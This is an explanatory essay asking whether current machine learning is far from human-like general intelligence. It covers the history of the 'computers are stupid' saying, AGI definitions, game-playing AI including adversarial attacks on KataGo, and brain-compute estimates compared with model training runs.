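# Is current machine learning far from human-like general intelligence? What "computers are stupid, people are smart" gets right

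## What the saying claims, and what would test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could learn and perform the range of tasks people can handle, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as people do. Narrow AI performs well only in the domain its makers built or trained it for, and for most of the field's history, which goes back to the 1950s, all AI was narrow. The main candidates for something broader today are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies train these models on enormous quantities of text, using enormous amounts of computation. Researchers disagree about how far the models are from general intelligence and whether more computation would close the gap.

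Sceptics sometimes sum up their case with the old saying that computers are fast but stupid, and people are slow but smart. On this view, a faster computer only does stupid things sooner, and engineers can't build a smart one because nobody understands well enough what makes people smart. Some parts of this argument have held up much better than others.

### Where the saying comes from

The saying usually runs that "Computers are incredibly fast, accurate and stupid", that human beings are slow, inaccurate and brilliant, and that the two together are powerful beyond imagination. Most websites credit it to Albert Einstein, but there is no good reason to believe them. Today in Science History's *Incredibly Quotes* describes an unsuccessful search for a primary source and attributes the saying to "Anonymous". Famous Scientists' *Misattributed Einstein Quotes* includes a variant about "a well-trained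 operator".

Tarah Wheeler, an information security researcher, looked for the saying's real source because she needed it for a citation. In Techdirt's *Misquoting Einstein Is Fast And Stupid, But Not Accurate* (2021), she describes starting from a single page, numbered 691, that the web developer Ben Shoemate had found in 2008. It took her several weeks and two libraries to find the paper it came from, by H. D. Couture and Marion Keyes in the 1969 proceedings of the Instrument Society of America. That is the earliest printing found through a documented search, but two leads point to earlier ones. Readers who commented on Wheeler's piece named a 1961 *Fortune* article by a writer called Pfeiffer, and the web column *Just who did you say said that?* credits David C. Hazen, a respected figure in aerospace, based on a book printed in 1967. The saying was therefore probably circulating in the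 1960s, but nobody has shown who coined it. The blunter wording "computers are stupid, people are smart" has no known author either.

The idea was common at the time. A 1959 text, reprinted in History of Information's *Human Versus Machine Intelligence and Communication (1959)*, warns that machines "cannot improvise on their own". McKinsey Quarterly's *The manager and the moron*, a mid-1960s essay for executives, calls the computer "a total moron", partly as praise, because a tool that stupid forces its owner to think through what he wants from it.

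*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a survey of the young field for *Fortune*, contains the fullest version of the argument. It comes from Arthur Samuel, an IBM consultant who had taught a computer to play checkers better than he did. Samuel attributed the computer's limits to people rather than to the machine. He argued that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than it takes to reproduce the intelligence in question. If he was right, our ignorance about the mind limits how intelligent machines can become, however fast they get.

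The optimists of the time helped the sceptics by predicting advances that did not arrive on schedule. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover an important mathematical theorem. He still stood by this in 1964, when, by Burck's account, no chess program played much better than an advanced novice.

People who built learning machines were still calling computers stupid long afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks that most current AI runs on, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2016 that researchers fight to make machines slightly more intelligent, "but they are still so stupid". Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, wrote that the real trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world", which Mind Matters (2018), an opinion site,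 quotes with approval. Bishop's journal review (2021) is titled *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*. Respectable people have held this view recently, but their remarks describe the machines of their own time and don't establish whether those of 2026 are stupid.

### Four claims in one sentence

The saying bundles at least four claims. Each needs its own test, because evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

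The instruction claim is that computers do only what somebody has told them to do. In Burck's strict version, the machine "must be told not merely what to do, but how", in minute detail. The claim would be weakened by a machine that did something well using rules that no person wrote, or could have written.

The speed claim is that calculating faster is different from being more intelligent. Samuel offered his checkers program as evidence. A game has about 10^40 possible choices, far too many for any computer to run through, so he gave the program rules of thumb. He also added one routine for remembering past positions and their outcomes, and another for improving how it appraised positions. The program was soon beating him consistently. Samuel was unimpressed. He said it won because memory, accuracy and speed let it finish in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take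 a person years. One way to test the speed claim is to keep a method fixed, add computing power, and see whether new abilities appear or the same results just arrive sooner. Changing the method while keeping computing power fixed is just as informative.

The narrowness claim is that a machine's skill stays in the domain where it began. The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in Burck's article that people can count on a computer only in situations its programmer anticipated, whereas a human decision maker has to do the right thing in unexpected ones too. Testing this claim requires trying a machine on many kinds of unfamiliar work, because one brilliant performance would neither confirm nor refute it.

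The final claim is that people learn more from less. In the same 2016 interview, Bengio complained that human workers had to label huge numbers of images to show a driving system which parts were pedestrians, and that neither people nor animals learn like that. Researchers use the term sample efficiency for how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. Measuring it means counting how many words or hours of practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

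The learning claim could be true of a machine even if the other three claims were false. For example, a system might need thousands of times more language than a child hears and still end up with broader skills than most adults.

### Programmed machines and trained machines

The instruction claim was almost literally true of most software in 1964. A person worked out and wrote down the rules, and the computer applied them. But people cannot state most of the rules they use, as Neisser and his colleague Oliver Selfridge had already noticed. Someone who picks a pattern out of a mass of impressions has somehow sorted the possibilities, but the basis of the sorting is often "unknown even to himself". The *McKinsey Quarterly* essay concludes from this that a manager cannot put on a computer what he cannot define.

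Training gets round this by putting examples in the place of the definition. Take a toy program whose only job is to guess the word that follows "salt and". A programmed version would hold a rule that somebody typed in: after "salt and", print "pepper". A trained version starts out knowing nothing. Suppose it has three candidates, "pepper", "water" and "sand", and keeps one adjustable number, a weight, for each. All three weights begin at 0. To turn weights into probabilities, the program raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each weight and divides each result by the sum of all three:

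P(word) = e^(weight of that word) / (sum of e^(weight) over all the words)

Three equal weights give each word a probability of one third. The program then processes the sentence "Pass the salt and pepper". In hindsight, "pepper" should have had a probability of 1 and the other words 0. The program subtracts the probability it predicted for each word from the probability it should have predicted, and adds the result to that word's weight. The weight for "pepper" goes up by 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and the weights for "water" and "sand" each go down by about 0.33. The next time the phrase appears, the same formula gives "pepper" a probability of 58%, and a second correction raises it to 72%.

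| | pepper | water | sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one correction | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| After two corrections | 72% | 14% | 14% |

The program followed instructions at every step, but none of them specified that pepper goes with salt. The programmer supplied the candidate words and a rule for learning from mistakes, and the program learned the pairing from the example.

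The toy's weights serve only one phrase, so nothing it learns about "salt and" helps with "fish and". A language model is a neural network, which passes text through many layers of weights that all phrases share. Adjusting the weights to correct a prediction for one sentence therefore changes the predictions for many others, which is how the model can respond sensibly to a sentence no one has written before. Real models also work with tokens, which may be words or parts of words, and choose among many thousands of them.

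The toy's corrections take a few dozen calculations, but a large model has billions of weights, and its makers correct them over trillions of tokens. Engineers call the total calculation used to train or run a system its compute, and they count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. When people argue about whether "more processing power" will produce intelligence, they mostly mean more weights and more text, and so more corrections.

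Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, teaches a model to predict a very large body of data. A model that has only been pretrained continues text. It may follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into something people can use. Engineers train it on examples of instructions followed well, and they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and is adjusted to make whatever succeeded more likely.

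Training refutes the literal form of the instruction claim. Samuel could still have answered that the intelligence comes from human teachers, who are now the millions of people who wrote the text. This is a serious answer for pretraining, because a person nearly always chose the word the model is trained to predict. It is weaker for reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, because training rewards any method that works, and that method may not appear in anyone's text. In the 1960s, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell gave a more sweeping reply. They said that humans are no less determinate than computers, because genes program them at birth and experience programs them afterward. If so, "it only follows rules" cannot distinguish stupid computers from smart people, because it is true of both at a low enough level.

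A person can also accept that machines learn without believing that AGI is coming. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable*, Denning and Lewis describe machine learning as programs that develop their function from examples rather than from programmers' rules. In the same passage, they suggest that machines may be unable to achieve general intelligence.

### What "general" would have to mean

How far a machine is from general intelligence depends on how we define it. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that remembered nothing from one day to the next would meet this definition if it could still do that work better than humans.

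*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It measures this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The paper tests ten broad abilities, which are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60%.

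The gap between those totals suggests rapid progress, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports zeros for both models on associative memory, memory for meaningful material and verbatim recall. A chatbot can look back over the current conversation or consult a file of notes, but ordinary use does not change its weights. In 1964 Neisser listed among the computer's defects that its intelligence "does not grow", and the 2025 measurements support him on this one point. The missing ability is usually called continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training has ended.

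Under equal weighting, such a zero removes only a tenth of the available marks. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% for processing speed and 0% for memory storage would still gain nine points toward AGI from the two combined. He doubts that a system unable to retain what it learns between sessions should be called generally intelligent. He adds that many current models simulate persistent memory by taking in very long texts at once or by looking things up in an outside store.

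How capable GPT-5 looks depends heavily on how its scores are averaged. Its working-memory scores in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* were 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for images and 50 for combining the senses. The ordinary average is 43.8. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is 1.9, because one very low score pulls down the whole product. (A tiny positive number replaces the zero, since otherwise the result would be zero.) Which average to use depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. For a factory buying software, it often can. But a person who could form no new memories would need constant help, however well read they were, and that seems a fair argument for the harsher average when the word in dispute is "general".

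The ten abilities don't include movement, so a machine could in principle score 100% and still be unable to fold a shirt. The economic definition is harder to satisfy in that respect, since much paid work is physical. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, rejects both kinds of measure and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The same machine can easily meet one definition and not another, and people who announce that AGI has arrived, or is decades off, have usually picked one without saying so.

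### Not understanding intelligence

The other half of the sceptics' argument is that the field does not understand intelligence well enough to build it. This could mean that scientists do not know how human minds work, that engineers do not know how to build good learning methods, or that nobody knows what a trained model contains. All three complaints have some truth in them, and people who repeat the saying tend to switch between them.

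A Mind Matters article, for example, correctly observes that we do not understand how human intelligence works or what consciousness is, then concludes that this "alone" makes a machine takeover much less likely than a string of embarrassing failures. That conclusion depends on a further premise, that engineers can only build what they first understand in people. Samuel openly held that premise, and it is a good one for a programmed machine, because whoever writes the rules must know them. He also considered the exception, a machine built as a copy of the brain, and thought it hopeless because too little was known about how the neurons connect.

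The premise is much weaker for a trained machine. Whoever wrote the toy predictor needed to know how to correct a weight, but not why people put pepper with salt. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, though this shows only that it is possible. Evolution searched blindly across a whole planet for hundreds of millions of years. A company can't run a blind search on that scale, so it needs a learning method good enough to make the search feasible.

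So not knowing a good learning method is the kind of ignorance that could stop the field. It is also the easiest of the three to check from outside, because with a poor method, performance levels off while compute keeps growing, or skills fail to carry over to new problems. Neuroscience might supply the missing method, in which case not knowing how brains learn would matter after all. It is an open question whether the method must come from there.

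Ignorance of what trained models contain is different, because it did not prevent anyone from building them. The rules a model follows are spread over billions of numbers that no person chose, and engineers cannot tell from looking at those numbers what the model knows or how it will behave. So neither confident believers nor confident sceptics can settle whether a model understands by looking inside it. They have to give it tasks and watch what it does, but a model trained on most of the public internet may have seen a task before, together with the answer.

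## Chess and Go: superhuman play without general ability

Board games avoid part of that problem. The result is clear, and within a few dozen moves the players usually reach a position that no earlier game contained, so a program can't rely on having seen the answer. For decades researchers treated chess as the leading test of machine intelligence. Machines have since passed that test and the harder one of Go without becoming generally intelligent.

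### How Deep Blue chose a move

In May 1997, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. The match came close to illustrating the old saying that computers are stupid and people are smart. According to Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, Deep Blue considered 200 million positions a second and Kasparov considered two.

A chess program looks ahead by building a game tree, in which each legal move leads to a new position and each reply leads to another. The program cannot follow most lines to the end of the game, so it stops after a certain number of half-moves (turns by one player) and scores the positions where it stops. It then works backwards from those scores, assuming that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program and choosing the move with the best score at its own turns.

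The number of positions to search grows quickly, because a typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. Looking six half-moves ahead means scoring 35^6 positions, or about 1.8 billion. In *Deep Blue*, their own account of the machine, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) give its average speed in the match's longer searches as 126 million positions a second. At that speed, six half-moves take 15 seconds and twelve take about 850 years. Yet Deep Blue looked an average of 12.2 half-moves ahead in three minutes.

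It managed this through alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the decision. Suppose the program has established that one move leaves it a pawn ahead. It turns to another move and finds that the opponent's first reply wins the program's queen. It can drop that move without examining the other 34 replies, because none of them could make it better than the first move. Pruning skips the most positions when the program examines the best moves first. A search *d* half-moves deep then scores roughly 2 × 35^(d/2) positions instead of 35^d.

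| Half-moves ahead | Time without pruning | Time with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 seconds | under a thousandth of a second |
| 8 | 5 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 8 months | 0.8 seconds |
| 12 | 850 years | 29 seconds |
| 14 | 1 million years | 17 minutes |

By the same arithmetic, speed alone adds little depth. A machine a thousand times faster would search only two half-moves further without pruning, and about four further with ideal pruning.

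Looking ahead is also useless if the positions at the end are scored wrongly. Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 patterns and added up their values, most of which people had set by hand. Scoring even a simple pattern took some knowledge of chess. For example, a rook is worth more on a column with no pawns in its way. A pawn that can capture an enemy pawn may soon leave its column, so the designers gave a rook behind such a pawn about half the usual bonus. Campbell and colleagues say this detail was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Grandmasters also prepared the machine's openings, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games biased it towards moves that strong players had favoured.

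Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. For the rematch, IBM more than doubled the number of chess chips, to 480, which made the machine about twice as fast. Even with ideal pruning, doubling the speed lets the machine search less than half a half-move deeper, where a half-move is one player's turn. The team spent "the vast majority" of its time between the matches on the evaluation function, which scores positions. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's builders, calls the speed of the chips "secondary", though still important, in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999).

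Six games are too few to divide the credit exactly between Deep Blue's hardware and its evaluation of positions, and the hardware helped the evaluation too. In an ordinary program, every extra piece of chess knowledge slows the search down. Deep Blue's chips scored a position in a fixed time however many patterns the designers used, so the designers could include thousands. People had still supplied nearly all of its chess knowledge, so the 1997 match did little to weaken the claim that computers do only what somebody has told them to do.

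### Why Go needed a different method

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns for chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Without pruning, a three-minute search at Deep Blue's speed would look a little over four half-moves ahead in Go.

The bigger obstacle was scoring positions. In chess, just counting the pieces gives a rough estimate of who is ahead. In Go all the stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on stones across the board. Strong players can judge this, but nobody managed to write their judgement down as rules. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes Go as so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked.

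AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned the judgement from examples. One neural network, the policy network, suggests promising moves. The team trained it on 30 million positions from games on an internet server until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. Then the network played against earlier versions of itself, and the team adjusted it to make the moves from its winning games more likely.

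A separate value network estimates who will win from a position. At first it memorised the results of the training games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result. The team fixed this by generating 30 million positions, each from a different game the program played against itself.

The two networks guide a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo runs many simulated lines of play from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest total of

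Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is how well the move has turned out in the simulations so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c sets how much weight exploration gets. (In simplified form, c is a constant.) Take c as 1. Suppose one move has Q = 0.50 and P = 0.5 after nine tries, for a total of 0.55. Another has Q = 0.48 and P = 0.2 after one try, for a total of 0.58. The search tries the second move next, even though the first looks slightly better so far. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. After all the simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

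AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how a single network started from random play, given only the rules. The method works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network suggests unaided. Training adjusts the network to suggest those moves and to predict the winner, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The team also trained a similar network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better but lost to the self-taught player.

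This is hard to reconcile with Arthur Samuel's view that making a machine intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence itself. DeepMind's engineers understood how to set up the learning, but neither they nor anyone else could have told AlphaGo Zero how to play Go that well.

### How much came from hardware

AlphaZero, the next version, applied the same algorithm to chess, Go and the Japanese chess variant shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a 100-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading traditional chess program. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

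That comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage. Running a neural network on one position takes far more arithmetic than adding up hand-written features, and the two programs ran on different hardware, so AlphaZero looked at fewer positions but did not necessarily do less calculation. The AlphaGo experiments better separate the effects of design and hardware. In 2016, AlphaGo ran both on one machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics chips and on a network of machines with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. The larger system won 77% of the games between them, a gap of about 210 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess and Go players. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, a better network design added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added around another 600. Ratings from different experiments aren't exactly comparable, but either design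 change seems to have improved play much more than a roughly twentyfold increase in hardware.

But the new methods needed a great deal of computation to work. AlphaGo Zero's final network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games. In chess and Go, more processing power could produce new ability once someone had found a learning method that could use it. A faster Deep Blue would not have become a strong Go player, and AlphaZero's learning method would have been far too slow on the computers of 1997.

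### The strategy that beats KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from their losses, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but couldn't see the network's weights.

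The first adversary exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule and trained a new adversary, which found a weakness in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

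The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. When KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Searching about 2,400 times more positions reduced KataGo's losses but didn't come close to removing the fault, because the same flawed network was guiding the search.

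The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player that amateurs beat easily. People can also copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

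KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 positions a move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More practice on ring positions.** This was KataGo's own defence, continued for longer. A new adversary still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, with KataGo searching 65,536 positions a move. Against the December 2023 version, another adversary found a completely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.
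- **An arms race.** The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 positions a move. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096, so this defence did achieve something.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. The researchers trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design without that restriction. It lost 78% of games to an adapted version of the attack.

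All three defences made attacks harder, and blocking a fixed attack was easy, but none of them stopped an attacker that could keep learning.

### What winning and losing at Go prove

Playing Go better than any human does not show that a program is intelligent. It is reasonable to infer intelligence from such skill in people, because someone who masters Go has normally used abilities that also work elsewhere. But DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the copy that played chess could not play Go. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, which is fair if "general" means that the same learning method worked for three board games.

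Games also suit that method unusually well. The rules are complete, both players see everything, it is always clear who won, and a computer can play millions of practice games at no risk. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter makes a similar point in Quartz's *Q&A* (2017), saying that situations in the world "don't come framed, like a chess game or a Go game". His example is being stuck in traffic on the way to give a lecture. With no list of legal moves to choose from, he had to weigh crossing a muddy strip of grass, speeding later to make up the time, and phoning to say he would be late.

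KataGo loses nearly every game to an adversary that amateurs can beat, but this doesn't show that it is stupid either. It remains far better than people at ordinary Go, and the adversary had unlimited practice against a player that never changed, an advantage no human opponent gets. Many human experts might also have an exploitable habit that someone could find by practicing against them in the same way.

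Although KataGo is an excellent Go player, the ring attack supports the sceptics' claim that people learn more from less data. A person who lost a large ring of stones would be on guard in the next game, whereas KataGo's weights stay the same until its developer trains it again. Even after training on many ring positions, it failed on new versions that look almost the same to a human. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily teach novices how to defend against the attack. KataGo had not learned this after millions of games.

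### The ten-year-old and the moving standard

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, gave the best-known version of the narrowness objection in *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a Scientific American interview after AlphaGo's victory. He argued that a ten-year-old was smarter than AlphaGo because the child can read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it. He said the field had built only "narrow savants". His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for software that could pass an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams entered, and none scored above 60% even on the multiple-choice questions.

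Etzioni was right about AlphaGo. But current language models can read a chapter and answer questions about it, and few people now accept that as proof of general intelligence. Supporters of AI often complain that sceptics treated chess, then Go, then reading comprehension as a test of intelligence, and decided each time a machine succeeded that the task had never needed intelligence. No machine could ever pass if every success disqualified the test.

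The complaint is justified against anyone who names a test as decisive and drops it once a machine passes. It is weaker when the test was a stand-in for something broader. People took chess as a sign of general ability because the two seemed to go together in humans, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess well without general ability. Giving up chess as a test was a reasonable response to that evidence. In the same interview, Etzioni also named a broader standard, the variety of things that one person can do, such as playing Go, crossing a street and cooking "a decent omelet". Reading a chapter doesn't meet that standard, so he doesn't have to change it to deny that a program that can read has general intelligence.

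Hofstadter still did not think that the AI of 2017 met his standard for intelligence. But he had long expected machines to approach human intelligence slowly and level off below it, and the victories of Deep Blue and AlphaGo made him doubt that they would level off at all.

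## The brain as a yardstick: enough hardware, too little knowledge

The human brain is the clearest example of general intelligence, so researchers have long used it to estimate how much calculation general intelligence takes. If the best computers calculate far more slowly than a brain, weak hardware could explain their failings, and faster chips might fix them, but if they already calculate as fast as a brain, they must be missing something else.

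### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec used it to estimate how much computing power matches a given amount of nerve tissue, because biologists understood the retina unusually well and robot builders had written programs that did a similar job.

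About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to produce one such report, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 reports × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions a second.

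Moravec's estimate depends on scaling by size, and other methods give different results. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that he had earlier scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. The researcher Anders Sandberg objected, in the exchange published as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), that the retina, which is flat and highly standardised, is a poor guide to the dense, three-dimensional cortex. He roughly estimated that groups of cortical neurons exchange 10^16 signals a second, each needing perhaps one instruction. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can as easily make one large neuron as two small ones.

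### Counting the signals between neurons

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a much more thorough attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task people can do, given the right software.

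"Enough" is a weaker standard than "necessary". In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the project to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an existing one. The count shows how many bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

The method Carlsmith trusts most starts from the signals between neurons. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse along a fibre to its synapses, the points where it connects to other neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks the average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. Each time a pulse reaches a synapse, a computer model has to work out the effect on the next neuron. A simple model can do this with about one operation, and he allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. The low and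 high figures then give

- low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 pulses a second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP a second
- high: 10^15 synapses × 1 pulse a second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP a second

Neurons also communicate in other ways, such as through chemicals that drift widely between cells. Carlsmith accepts that some of these mechanisms may matter to what the brain does. But most are slower or less precise than ordinary pulses, so he doubts that modelling them would add much to the total. He is less sure how much calculation it would take to model learning.

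His other methods start from different facts about the brain:

| Starting point | Reasoning | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | Neural networks that predict the retina's signals, scaled up 1,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | A program that recognises images, scaled up to the whole brain | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication | The brain's internal traffic, multiplied by the ratio of calculation to traffic in supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
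| Energy | The most that an ideal computer could do on the brain's 20 watts | at most about 7 × 10^21 |

The visual-cortex estimate shows how much guesswork goes into these numbers. An efficient image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, which makes 10^10 FLOP a second. Carlsmith assumes in his middle case that matching human image recognition would take 100 times as much, or 10^12, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Dividing by those shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP a second for the whole brain. He calls his inputs here "very made-up".

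The energy method relies on Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The principle applies to the kind of operation computers perform, and the brain may not work that way, so the method may not give a firm upper limit on the brain's computation.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates. He also assumes that a powerful enough computer could do any cognitive task a brain can.

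Computers reached his central range some time ago. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do up to 10^14 FLOP a second, and the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan could do 4 × 10^17. Moravec had predicted that a $10,000 computer would do 10^13 operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. The hardware arrived at the early end of that forecast, but nobody had software that could make it do what a brain does.

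### Thirty years of brain activity

Running a trained system takes far less computation than training it, so it is fairer to compare a language model's training with the years a person spends learning. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform about 10^24 FLOP in that time.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. These figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI calculated the GPT-4 figure from the training hardware and the length of the run, and labels it "low-precision".

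On the central estimate, GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much calculation as thirty years of brain activity, and Grok 4's used about 500 times as much. These ratios vary enormously across the range of brain estimates. The table shows how long a brain would need to do as much calculation as each training run.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
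| 10^13 | 67,000 years | 1.6 million years |
| 10^15 | 670 years | 16,000 years |
| 10^17 | 7 years | 160 years |
| 10^21 | 6 hours | 6 days |

If 10^15 is roughly right, a lack of computing power cannot be the main reason GPT-4 fell so far short of an educated adult. People would be getting much more general ability from much less calculation, which would suggest that brains use a better learning method, start with an advantage, or learn from better experience. At 10^13, the gap is a hundred times wider. At 10^17, GPT-4 had only as much calculation as a child's brain has done, so a shortage of compute might explain many of its failings, though not Grok 4's. At 10^21, both models have had less calculation than a brain does in a week, so the comparison would give no reason to think that current methods are poor. Carlsmith thinks 10^21 is unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

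Brains start with an advantage because evolution shaped them before birth, but they can inherit only a limited amount of specific knowledge. By Moravec's figures, the human genome holds a few billion bits and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so the genome cannot list the connections, let alone a setting for each. It could easily contain a good learning method, though, and that may be what engineers are missing.

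A brain-like computer would also need a lot of memory. Moravec allowed one byte of memory per synapse, or 100 terabytes in all. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes just to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program rebuilt the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Comparing energy use avoids having to count the brain's operations. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 5 megawatt-hours in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours, nearly 60,000 times as much energy as the brain. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP a second, the training took about 500 times as many operations, and each operation used more than 100 times as much energy. Better chips could reduce the energy used per operation, but only better methods could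 reduce the number of operations.

### Marble and cathedrals

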